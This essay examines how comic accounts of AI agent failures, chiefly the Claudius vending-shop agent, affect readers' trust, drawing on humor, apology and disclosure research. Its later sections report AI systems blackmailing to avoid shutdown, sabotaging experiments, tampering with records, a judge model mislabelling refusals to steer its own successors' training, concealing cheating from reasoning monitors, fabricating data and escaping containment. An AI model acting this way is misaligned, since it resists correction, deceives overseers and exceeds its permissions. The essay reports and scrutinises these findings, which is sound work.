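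Someone who reads about Claudius might like the agent more, believe that Anthropic is honest, become more willing to let Claude handle money, or decide that agents are unlikely to do much harm. The same story can strengthen some of these attitudes and weaken others. For example, a reader could find Claudius charming but refuse to give it a credit card because they believe Anthropic's account of its mistakes.

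*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a research review, describes a survey in which Lee and colleagues asked people about different ways a robot could respond to its own mistake. An apology made the robot seem more likeable and more competent. Compensation made people most satisfied with the service, but an apology made them more willing to use it again. A company that measured only satisfaction would therefore have chosen compensation, even though an apology was better for keeping customers.

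### The pratfall effect

Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966), in *The Effect of a Pratfall on Increasing Interpersonal Attractiveness*, played students a tape of someone trying out for a college quiz team. The candidate answered 92 percent of the questions correctly in some versions and 30 percent in others. Some listeners also heard the candidate spill coffee on a new suit. The accident made the excellent candidate more attractive and the mediocre one less attractive. Psychologists call this the pratfall effect and usually explain that a blunder makes a very impressive person more approachable.

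The effect is not very robust. Helmreich, Aronson and LeFan (1970), in *To Err Is Humanizing Sometimes*, found it only among people with average self-esteem. Those with high or low self-esteem preferred the competent person who did not blunder. Jones (1987), in *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, complained that hardly anyone had worked out which conditions strengthen or weaken the effect. Jones divided blunders into central and peripheral, depending on whether they involve the skill on display. Spilling coffee is peripheral because it has no bearing on whether someone knows the answers.

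Claudius's blunders were mostly failures at its main job, which was running a shop. It sold metal cubes below cost. The blazer episode was also a failure at the job, though it may look more like spilled coffee, because the agent was supposed to keep accurate records and was inventing meetings. These failures are peripheral only to a reader who thinks Claude's main talent lies elsewhere, such as in programming. In that case, the pratfall effect would predict that the story makes Claude more likeable to people who already admire it and less likeable to people who think AI is mediocre. Researchers could check this by asking readers what they think of Claude before showing them the story. But Aronson and his colleagues measured only attraction, so even a perfect replication with Claudius would not show whether readers thought Anthropic was honest or agents were safe.

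### Faulty robots

Experiments with robots are a little more relevant to AI agents. In *To err is robot* (2017), Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues had 45 people work with a small humanoid robot that either performed flawlessly or made mistakes. Participants noticed the mistakes but did not necessarily reject the robot, and they typically reacted by laughing or shifting their gaze. The World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017) reports that participants liked the faulty robot significantly more than the flawless one. They did not rate it as significantly less intelligent.

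This is good evidence that people can become fond of a machine they see make mistakes, but weak evidence about trust, because nobody depended on the robot for anything important.

Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) looked at reliance more directly in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* Forty people visited a house where a robot behaved either normally or erratically. Those who met the erratic robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy. In both groups, the robot then made odd requests, such as to throw away someone's unopened letters or pour orange juice on a plant. The robot's earlier errors made little difference to whether people complied.

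Participants may have complied because they assumed the researchers had everything under control. Office workers may assume the same of software their employer has approved. Someone who laughs at Claudius and calls agents unreliable in a survey may still approve a payment that an agent requests at work. A study of failure stories should therefore record what readers let an agent do as well as what they say about it.

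### Breaking one's own bad news

Lawyers have long advised clients to reveal damaging facts before the other side does, which researchers call "stealing thunder". Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave students simulated trials in which a damaging fact was absent, came from the opposing lawyer, or came first from the lawyer whose case it hurt. The fact did less damage when that lawyer revealed it first, apparently because this made the lawyer more credible.

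Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) applied the idea to organizations in *Stealing Thunder*. People rated an organization as more credible when it announced its own crisis than when someone else broke the news. People who found it more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe. The organization gained a reputation for honesty by telling the truth, and part of the benefit was that people worried less about the same crisis.

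Confessing first may also reduce the attention people pay to later reports. Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016), in *Is Old News No News?*, found that people paid less attention to bad publicity about a crisis if the organization had already disclosed it. Something similar could have happened when the *New Yorker* printed Claudius's complaint about a real worker, eight months after Anthropic's post, because readers who already knew about the blazer had less reason to read the paragraph.

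*Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors it was being used on them. Ploum's essay could affect readers the same way, since it calls the whole performance advertising.

These results probably transfer better to Anthropic than the robot studies do, because an organization is admitting something about itself. However, the researchers varied who revealed a damaging fact and when, not how many other damaging facts the organization kept back. They also studied facts that came out anyway, whereas most of what happened at the office fridge would probably have stayed in the office if Anthropic had written nothing. Readers might therefore give Anthropic more credit than they would give a company trying to publish before a reporter does, or they might give it less, because $200 worth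 of bad pricing is a minor thing to admit.

### What laughter does to seriousness

According to the benign violation theory, people find something funny when it seems "simultaneously wrong yet okay" (McGraw, Warren and Kan, 2015, *Humorous Complaining*). McGraw and Warren (2010) tested the theory in *Benign Violations* with scenarios, including one about a church that raffled off a large SUV to attract members. Churchgoers were less amused than other people, presumably because they cared more about what churches ought to do. Distance can also make a violation seem benign. In later experiments, McGraw and other colleagues found that feeling far away from something, in space or otherwise, makes it less threatening. A failure story about a fridge in a San Francisco lunchroom is remote for most readers, but less so for someone whose employer has just bought an agent.

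If the theory is right and people laugh only at what already seems harmless, their laughter may result from that judgment rather than cause it. A reader who found Claudius hilarious and felt reassured may have been relaxed about AI before opening the article. To test whether comedy makes failures look harmless, researchers have to randomly assign people to a funny or a serious version of the same message.

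*Not a Problem* (McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach, 2015) compared funny and serious versions of public service announcements. People who saw a funny version thought the social problem was less important to solve. The researchers then worked with a nonprofit that wanted to teach young adults about sexual health. Its funny announcements prompted fewer people to search for health information than a serious one did. This second result is more convincing because it concerns what people did rather than an opinion they reported.

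Schiro (2016), in *Using Humor to “Sell” Good Life Choices*, extended the work with four more studies, some about texting while driving. Humor trivialized the message even when people didn't find it funny. When they found it very funny, they liked the advertisement more, which could offset this effect. Schiro concluded that funny advertisements may still be worthwhile because more people see them.

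That is also the best defense of the vending machine stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious report reaches 10,000 people and persuades 10 percent of them to read more about the risks of agents, while a funny one reaches 200,000 and persuades 2 percent. The funny report gets 4,000 people to read more, and the serious one gets 1,000. But the funny report also leaves 196,000 people who have heard about the problem and didn't read more about it. If the joke convinced them that the problem was trivial, they may be harder to persuade next time.

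Whether it convinces them may depend on what they already knew. The announcements were about well-known dangers, so a joke could easily make those dangers seem smaller. Many readers of the Claudius story had probably never considered that an agent might invent a meeting and record it as fact, so even a trivialized warning may worry them more than no warning.

In *All Joking Aside*, Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) tested whether comedians' material on political issues changed people's opinions. People argued less with a funny message but discounted it as only a joke, so it did little to change their opinions at first. The study found some evidence of a delayed effect, as if people later remembered the point but forgot that it came from a comedian. A survey taken immediately after someone reads about Claudius could therefore miss a later change of opinion in either direction.

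Humor can weaken a user's complaint too. PsyPost's *Humorous complaining* describes a study in which people read negative Amazon reviews. They preferred the funny ones and found them more helpful, but were less willing to offer those reviewers sympathy or compensation. A user who posts a funny account of an agent's mistake may therefore reach more people but get a smaller refund. A large audience can also put pressure on the company, though. When United Airlines refused to pay for a musician's broken guitar, his comic song about it attracted millions of views and became a public relations disaster for the airline.

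### Chatbots that apologize

The experiments most relevant to AI agents come from 2025 and 2026. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, a user called Alice noticed, and the chatbot apologized and corrected itself. The chatbot got a reservation time wrong, invented a citation, or suggested that Alice go into nursing or teaching because she was a woman. Participants chose the apology they preferred from each pair they saw. Some apologies were a bare "I'm sorry", some explained the cause of the error, and others expressed sympathy for the trouble.

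People generally preferred explanations, but they preferred sympathy after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented citation. The wording of the explanations may partly account for the citation result. The chatbot explained the wrong reservation time by saying it had overlooked a time zone, a specific error that someone could fix. It explained the citation by saying it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, which is true but would apply equally to any later citation.

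If these results apply here, Anthropic's specific explanation of Claudius's discounts should reassure readers more than its admission that it could not explain the identity episode, and that reaction would be somewhat justified.

Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether each error would make them angry or lead them to stop using the chatbot. The averages were 3.69 for the invented citation, 3.43 for the wrong reservation and 3.27 for the bias, and the differences were not statistically significant. But after the wrong reservation, participants were significantly more willing to trust the chatbot to be right next time than after either of the other errors. A company that judged the damage only by its users' anger would have missed this difference in trust.

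The study has important limits. It compared apologies only with one another, and had no condition in which the chatbot corrected itself without apologizing. The correction always worked, and Alice always ended up satisfied. Participants judged what happened to a fictional user, which is unlike being a real customer but fairly similar to reading a story about someone else's AI.

They were not inclined to treat chatbots as people, either, scoring an average of 2.39 out of 7 for attributing human mental qualities to them. When explaining who was responsible for a chatbot's behavior, about 31 percent pointed to the people who make or use it. One wrote, "The humans behind the AI are responsible." This is some evidence against the worry that a humanlike agent will take the blame for its developer's mistakes, although the chatbot in these conversations had no name, job or other character details.

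### Chatbots and robots that joke

Science Says' *Humor makes it easier to forgive AI mistakes* summarizes four online experiments that Yuguang Xie and colleagues at Hefei University of Technology ran with 1,919 people. A customer service chatbot made a mistake and responded with or without a joke. Forgiveness rose by up to 47.8 percent when the chatbot made fun of itself, with lines such as "My non-brain just froze", and by up to 33.9 percent when it made a cheerful joke instead. The gains were smaller in after-sales service, at 25.6 percent for self-mocking jokes and 15.7 percent for cheerful ones.

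These percentages are less precise than they sound. If forgiveness is an average rating on a seven-point scale, a one-point rise is a 50 percent increase from 2 but only a 20 percent increase from 5. The percentages also don't show how many people changed their minds.

The limit of the effect matters more than its size. Humor helped when the chatbot recommended the wrong color of sweater, but not when it refused a refund that the customer was owed. Many of Claudius's mistakes in 2025 resemble the sweater error. When Opus 4.6 withheld $3.50 from a simulated customer the following year, it made almost exactly the kind of mistake that humor did not repair. The sum was tiny, so how severe a mistake seems may depend on whether the customer was treated unfairly as well as on the money involved.

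Severity mattered in other experiments too. *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* cites earlier work in which a service robot's joke improved customers' evaluations if the failure was not severe. *Polite or playful?* (2026) reports three online experiments on whether customers would speak badly of a business after its robot failed. After minor failures, a humorous apology worked better from a robot that people saw as warm, and a polite one from a robot they saw as competent. After severe failures, the polite apology worked better for both. The researchers found that a mismatched apology violated people's expectations. By that logic, jokes would suit a shopkeeper called Claudius better than an agent sold for checking contracts, even if both run on the same model.

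The customer's purpose also matters. OwnYourAI's *The influence of AI service robots' humorous response strategies on consumer forgiveness* describes three studies by Yu, Deng and Cao, with 780 people. Customers who were there for pleasure forgave a joking robot more readily because it seemed warm. Those with a practical purpose preferred a plain reply, which made the robot seem competent. The same person could therefore enjoy reading a story about a vending machine and later hold it against the product when choosing payroll software.

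Researchers disagree about self-mockery. Xie and colleagues found that it won the most forgiveness. But *Self-enhancing or self-deprecating* (2025) reports three experiments on faulty service robots in which customers were more willing to keep using a robot whose humor was self-enhancing, because it seemed more playful and more expert. Both results could be right, since people may readily forgive a machine that calls itself stupid but prefer not to use it again.

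None of these studies shows what happens when people work with an agent for weeks. *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology* (Kim, Cha and Jo, 2026) describes a planned experiment that would come somewhat closer. Participants will sort boxes with a simulated warehouse robot, which will either deliver a box late or bring the wrong one, then give an ordinary or a humorous apology. The researchers expect the humorous apology to restore more trust than the ordinary one after a late box, but to do no better, or even backfire, after a wrong one.

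The experiment may be too small to show whether a joke's effect on trust depends on how serious the error is. It is planned for 160 people, with a fifth expected to drop out, leaving 128. If a joke raises trust by half a standard deviation (a medium-sized effect) after the minor error and does nothing after the serious one, which is roughly the pattern that Xie and colleagues found, a study of 128 people would have only about a 30 percent chance of detecting the difference. It could reliably detect a complete reversal, in which the joke raises trust after one error and lowers it by the same amount after the other. The "high severity" error is also only a wrong box and some lost points, which is much less serious than a deleted database.

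### Humanlike machines and repeated apologies

A humanlike presentation can also make people less forgiving. Choi, Mattila and Bolton found in *To Err Is Human(-oid)* that customers expect more warmth from humanoid robots and are therefore more dissatisfied when one handles the service badly. Rutsatz (2026) of the University of Augsburg describes five experiments in which a restaurant robot brought the wrong order. A humanlike voice could convey social support, but a more humanlike appearance had no comparable effect. According to *When customers know it's AI*, the more human a customer service AI sounds, the more people judge it by human standards. Customers who were moved by an apology may feel deceived when they learn that software wrote it.

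Readers of a comic failure story know from the start that the agent is software, so they are unlikely to feel deceived about that, but their expectations of it may still change. Someone who has come to think of an agent as a well-meaning colleague may be more hurt when it gives out their address than someone who thinks of it as a program with bad settings.

In three experiments by Huang (2021), customers were less willing to complain to others about a failure by an AI recommendation system than about the same failure by a human employee, but they blamed the company equally. If this holds for agents, few angry posts after a failure don't show that customers have excused the company.

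*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments in which apologies, explanations and promises stopped restoring people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity as its errors accumulated. A broken promise reduced trust more sharply than simpler attempts at repair. The same may apply to a series of stories about one agent. Readers may enjoy the first account of runaway discounts and accept that better tools will help, but be less patient with a third account of the same fault.

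Almost all of this research measures how people receive an apology. *From Apology to Action* (2026) tests whether the apologizer then behaves better. Its experiments pair two copies of the same language model in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. After each outcome, the models can apologize, and the researchers track whether they then cooperate. Claudius's own behavior did not improve for long, since it soon brought back the discounts it had abolished.

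### When the company makes the joke

In most of the experiments on humorous chatbots and robots, the machine jokes about its own mistake to the customer it has just failed. Claudius, by contrast, was funny because it was entirely serious about the blazer. The jokes in Project Vend came from Anthropic, and people judge a company's jokes more harshly than a robot's.

Shin and Larson (2020), in *The Bright and Dark Sides of Humorous Response to Online Customer Complaint*, studied people who watch a company answer someone else's complaint on social media. A humorous answer made the company seem more exciting but less trustworthy. They advise companies to avoid humor when trustworthiness is critical, and when the customer has complained in a neutral tone. Readers of a failure story are onlookers too, so this is probably the closest match among the marketing studies. It suggests that a joke could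 undermine the reputation for candor that the disclosure was meant to build. But a company that answers a complaint with a joke may seem to be avoiding the complaint, whereas Anthropic volunteered its failure and described it at length.

People who suffered the failure react worse to jokes about it. *Don't Humor Me!* (Honora, Japutra and Septianto, 2025) found that a company's joke made affected customers think less of its morality, mainly because they were more likely to hear it as sarcasm. They then felt worse and forgave less. Jokes did less harm if the company had already solved the problem, or if the failure had little to do with its core business. By this standard, Kilpatrick joked about Gemini's self-loathing too early, because Google was still working on a fix, though his audience was mostly amused strangers.

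It's unclear whether the snack shop's failure counts as a failure in Anthropic's core business. Anthropic sells agents and ran the shop to find out how well they work on their own, so anyone considering such an agent would have good reason to treat the failure as central. But customers may regard the shop as a sideshow because the company doesn't sell snacks, and the comic telling, with its details about fridges and tungsten, encourages that view.

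Self-mockery worked well for Xie's chatbots, but it can backfire for a company. *The Perils of Using Self-Deprecating Humor in Service Recovery Communication* (2025) reports two studies in which it made customers uncomfortable, less forgiving and less likely to return. The effect was worse when the joke seemed less benign. Perhaps people think a chatbot can't help its mistakes, whereas a company could have hired more staff. A developer that mocks its own agent is somewhere between the two, because it built the agent.

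Warren and McGraw (2016), in *When Does Humorous Marketing Hurt Brands?*, found that an advertisement could make people laugh and still leave them with a worse opinion of the brand, particularly if the humor was threatening. A story about an agent that jokes about locking an owner out of their own business might have that effect, though one about an agent that buys too many eggs is unlikely to.

### An experiment on the stories themselves

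None of these experiments measured how a developer's comic story about its own agent affects readers' opinions of the developer. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning readers to different accounts of the same incident, with the same facts in the same order. Half the accounts would be comic and half plain. In some, the agent would run a snack shop, and in others it would make the same errors while paying a company's suppliers. Some readers would learn that the developer wrote the account, and others that a journalist did.

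Afterward, the researchers would ask readers how much they liked the agent and how honest they considered the developer. To measure reliance, they could give each reader $10 of real money and let them decide how much of it an agent may spend without asking. If readers who laughed at the story also let the agent spend the full $10, that would be stronger evidence of trust than their survey answers.

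The researchers need to compare readers' estimates of risk with the agent's actual rate of serious errors, because a comic story might calm someone who was too frightened to begin with. They could first measure that rate by running the agent on a few hundred purchases. Suppose it makes a serious error in 8 percent of purchases. If readers of the plain account guess 9 percent and readers of the comic one guess 3 percent, the comic version has misled people. If they guess 30 and 10 percent, it has brought people closer to the truth.

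The study would need about 800 readers, half reading the comic version and half the plain one, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fairly small difference between them (one-fifth of a standard deviation). Testing whether comedy misleads people more about payments than about snacks would take about four times as many readers, if that difference were equally small. It would also be worth asking the same readers again a few weeks later, to see whether they remember the invented payment account or only the blazer.

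## What a published failure reveals about unpublished ones

An experiment could show that readers trust Anthropic more after reading about Claudius, but not whether that added trust is justified. That depends on what else the company knows but has not published. Outsiders can only infer this, and some published failures give them much better evidence than others.

### How far one story should move a reader

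Imagine that every developer is either candid, and publishes important failures even when they hurt, or selective, and publishes only what does it little harm. A reader starts out thinking the two equally likely. Then the developer publishes a funny failure. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, compares how often each kind of developer would have done that:

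P(candid | story) = P(story | candid) × P(candid) ÷ [P(story | candid) × P(candid) + P(story | selective) × P(selective)]

If candid developers publish a funny failure 90 percent of the time and selective ones 80 percent, seeing one published raises a reader's belief that the developer is candid from 50 percent to about 53 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.85). If candid developers publish a damaging failure 60 percent of the time and selective ones 10 percent, seeing one published raises that belief from 50 percent to about 86 percent (0.30 ÷ 0.35). These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often either kind of developer publishes its failures.

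The funny story may be true and still be weak evidence, because a selective firm would have been happy to publish it too. Evidence earns trust when an untrustworthy developer would probably not have produced it. With these numbers, it would take about fifteen funny stories to match one damaging report, assuming each story is independent evidence. But once one story has proved popular, either kind of firm will want to publish another.

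A reader can also learn from what is missing. Suppose the reader knows that the developer has a damaging failure on file, but sees only the funny one. Candid firms would hold back the damaging report 40 percent of the time and selective ones 90 percent, so the reader's belief that the developer is candid drops to about 33 percent, well below where it started. But it is hard for a reader to find out that an unpublished failure exists.

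### When silence is bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it, but doesn't have to. They showed that buyers should assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers' agents make serious errors in 0 to 10 percent of tasks, with every rate equally common. If all developers kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 5 percent. Developers with lower rates would seem worse than they are, so they would publish their rates. Buyers would then assume 7.5 percent for the rest, so developers below 7.5 would publish too, and so on until only the very worst were silent.

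Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why this process can stop early. Suppose only half of the developers have measured their error rate, and buyers can't tell which half. A developer may then be silent only because it hasn't measured its rate. In the example, buyers would estimate a silent developer's error rate at about 5.9 percent, so a developer that had measured 9 percent would look much better by saying nothing.

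AI developers are often in Dye's situation, and sometimes they really don't know about a problem. Cheng points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, the step-by-step text that supervisors read to catch misconduct. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests. Until it discovered those failures, OpenAI was silent about them because it didn't know they existed, but an outsider could not have known whether it was hiding them.

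Standard tests help, because once everyone knows a developer runs a test, a missing result looks bad. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate headings for independent outside testing on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. If next year's report omitted one, people would ask why. A story about an office shop has no expected contents, so few readers would notice if the shopkeeper's notes were missing.

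### Disclosures that cost something

The three largest American AI developers have all published findings that are much more uncomfortable for them than the story of a fridge full of tungsten. How much credit each developer deserves depends on whether it could have kept its findings private and how much publishing them harmed it.

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from across the industry, including its own, would take harmful actions in simulated jobs, such as blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, covers newer models and four more kinds of misconduct, again in simulation. A cynic would notice that rivals look worst in two of the tests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, while no Claude model did. When a fictional founder wanted help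 covering up a suspicious payment, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.

But Claude models looked worst in a third test, a result especially awkward for Anthropic. The researchers asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its operator. The other model had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt warned that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6 percent of calls, against 11.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When the prompt attached the warning to the opposite label, Mythos Preview's error rate fell to 16.7 percent. It was apparently mislabelling refusals to influence how Anthropic trained its successors.

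Developers use models as judges to train and monitor other models, so this finding casts doubt on a tool Anthropic depends on. The researchers saw the same pattern in the auditing agent that had produced every transcript in their study. They also warned that they had chosen cases involving values Claude models tend to defend, so the study may exaggerate the gap between developers. I think this is much stronger evidence of candor than Project Vend, though weaker than an admission that something went wrong outside a simulation.

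Google's disclosure was narrower. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to a passage that Cheng quotes from the report, words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. Google had in effect taught the model to keep quiet about cheating, as the share that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

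Hardly anyone outside Google could have discovered this, so publishing it is good evidence of candor. Google also risked little by publishing it, because the run was small, no product came from it, and the episode could be presented as a reason for Google's policy of not penalizing what models write in their reasoning.

OpenAI had less choice about some of its disclosures. During an internal security test, its models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could hardly have kept that private, because another company was affected. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes six further incidents, which are better evidence because OpenAI could have kept most of them private. Models had concealed mistakes, looked for login credentials nobody had given them, and put files on the public internet. One invented earnings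 data that it could not find, roughly as Claudius had invented a payment account.

The earliest of the six dated from October, about eleven months before OpenAI announced it. The company was also under scrutiny by then, and the research on stealing thunder suggests that even a selective firm may confess when it expects others to find out. OpenAI did commit to publishing future cases within six business days if they are ready and within twelve if they need a minor investigation, though complex ones may take longer. Employees who want an incident published and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

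Four days after that announcement, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. The company recounted this in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but the account revealed little new about the escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) had already covered the company's incident report, under a headline that also mentioned a failed kill switch. The pause is more revealing than the document, because OpenAI gave up eleven days of work on its best models in a very competitive industry, and a firm that cared only about looking responsible would have looked for a less disruptive response.

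### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources say many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and some have given misleading accounts of their own reasoning. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives were out of touch with the risks.

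Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The article also doesn't show that either company is hiding its concerns. Leaders at both have said publicly that AI is advancing too fast to keep safe. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security, and its spokesperson added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

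Still, the public has heard mostly general warnings about these models and has little evidence about any particular one. Developers publish a system card when they release a model, so a model that stays internal may never get one. Anthropic had already released all the Claude models it named as its shopkeepers, so stories about them, funny or not, reveal very little about the models that worry the staff.

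Dye's argument depends on outsiders not knowing whether a firm has anything to report. If employees say that it does, as in the Axios article, the firm can no longer expect readers to assume it is silent because it has nothing to report. If neither company publishes more detail in the coming months, readers will have better grounds for suspicion than they had before November.

### Are frightening stories advertising too?

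Ploum called the newsroom's vending machine an advertisement, and critics say much the same about alarming disclosures, which make a model look powerful where a funny failure makes it look likeable. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* lists a headline with the question "Real worry or marketing?" about Anthropic's admission that Claude had broken into other companies' systems.

The Internet Governance Project makes the most developed version of this argument. It compares safety researchers to doctoral students who must find a statistically significant result or have wasted their time. It argues that a finding that advanced models are ordinary computing infrastructure would not make the front page, so researchers keep looking for dangerous autonomy until they find it.

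Developers also put their failures to use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for governments to impose security requirements on the industry. It also recommends putting advanced AI, which OpenAI sells, "into defenders' hands".

The motive alone doesn't settle the matter. Like Ploum's charge, this one can be tested only if it rules something out. It should rule out a developer blaming its failures on its own carelessness, since that admission probably won't attract customers, as a claim that its model is dangerously clever may. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the six incidents were due partly to faster progress than expected and partly to things the company could have done better internally. Many security experts went further and said that basic precautions would have prevented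 many such incidents.

The marketing theory would also be less plausible if alarming disclosures reliably harmed the companies' interests. In August, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were causing widespread concern while US lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Few marketing departments would want that, although an established company may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Sales would be a more direct test, but only the companies have those figures. If business customers bought less after frightening reports and the developer kept publishing them, advertising would be a poor explanation.

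The transcripts that Lynch and colleagues published allow a partial test of the Internet Governance Project's claim that autonomy disappears once outsiders know the setup. The setup matters a great deal. The researchers acknowledge that they searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some. But when they removed the sentence about training, Mythos Preview still chose the wrong label in 27.8 percent of calls, usually by reinterpreting refusal as obedience to some higher rule.

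Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the focus on messaging in remarks that Willison (2026) quoted on August 16. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI, but he blamed decades of distrust of companies, governments and the tech industry more than warnings from people like him. Some people had urged Anthropic to run a "glitzy marketing campaign", but he thought actually curing cancer would work and a campaign would not, because most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive.

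Amodei's remarks agree with the Bayesian argument, because any company can promise a cure but only a capable one can deliver it. They are also what a chief executive accused of fearmongering would want to say. He was discussing campaigns with a positive spin, so his remarks don't reveal what Anthropic hoped to gain from a story about a blazer. Curing cancer would prove that Anthropic's models are useful, but it wouldn't show that the company is open about their faults.

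### What the law makes developers report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Both laws require some incident reports, but their thresholds are high.

The California act, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition covers tampering with a model, theft of a model and loss of control of one, if death or injury results. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside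 tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

In the EU, developers of models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

Comic failures fall far below these thresholds. Claudius lost about $200. It also invented a meeting with security staff and reported it to its supervisors, which sounds a little like the deception described in the Californian clause, but this was not a step toward catastrophe. The price-fixing took place in a simulation. The European clause on fundamental rights is the most likely to cover a failure that newspapers treat as funny. An AI manager in the EU that paid women less than men might qualify, even if its other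 mistakes were comic.

Most of the alarming disclosures probably fall below the thresholds too. Anthropic's misconduct studies were tests designed to provoke misconduct, and Google's training error harmed nobody. Chen described OpenAI's publication of the six incidents as voluntary, because the industry has no framework "with explicit disclosure standards". Developers therefore have a lot of discretion over whether to publish failures that are too serious to be funny but don't have to be reported.

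Because reporting thresholds depend heavily on the harm done, a near miss may leave no official record. Requiring developers to report only the failures they find can also discourage them from looking. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes something closer to a duty to look. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases (evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in aviation) an aspiration.

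OpenAI applies its framework to models it has released but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might circumvent oversight. California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027. A reader who hears of no incidents at a developer therefore can't conclude that none happened, or even that none were reported.

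### Checks for a reader

Readers of a funny failure story can first check whether the developer published the logs or only a narrative with screenshots. Lynch and colleagues put all their transcripts online, including 240 from the sabotage test, so a skeptic can look for runs the paper doesn't discuss. Nobody can do that for the episode in which Claudius claimed to have visited Evergreen Terrace.

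An anecdote should also come with a failure rate and a definition of what counts as a failure. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible, by the usual 95 percent standard, with a true failure rate as high as 16 percent. In Google's training error, anyone who had counted only the words associated with cheating would have reported a large improvement while the cheating got worse. It also matters who did the counting. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort most of their transcripts into categories, though their own study found that models can be unreliable judges.

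Readers can judge the severity of a fault by imagining it in a more important job and asking what would stop it there. With Claudius, the safeguard was often a person at Andon Labs who had to approve the purchase. A developer that plans to remove that person should say what will replace them.

A good account of a failure describes a fix that an outsider could check, not just a hope that better tools will help. OpenAI's statement that it can now stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order is specific enough to be proved wrong. A good account also reports the fix's side effects. When Lynch and colleagues gave the judges stricter definitions, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, but it gave no valid label in 75.6 percent of calls, mostly because it refused to choose.

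Outside access is more valuable when the developer can't control what the outsiders write. The *Journal*'s reporters were free to write what they wanted about the test in their newsroom. Lynch and colleagues' study had co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute and from MATS, a research training program, but it was a joint project with Anthropic, published on Anthropic's blog.

The last check is whether the developer also publishes worse findings, and whether someone who enjoyed the funny story would come across them. Anthropic publishes such findings, and its posts about the shop point to some, but few people who laughed at the blazer story will have followed a footnote to a system card. Readers who start with the serious research won't learn much about the shop either, because the introduction to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* mentions Project Vend only as a "profitable in-office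 shop".
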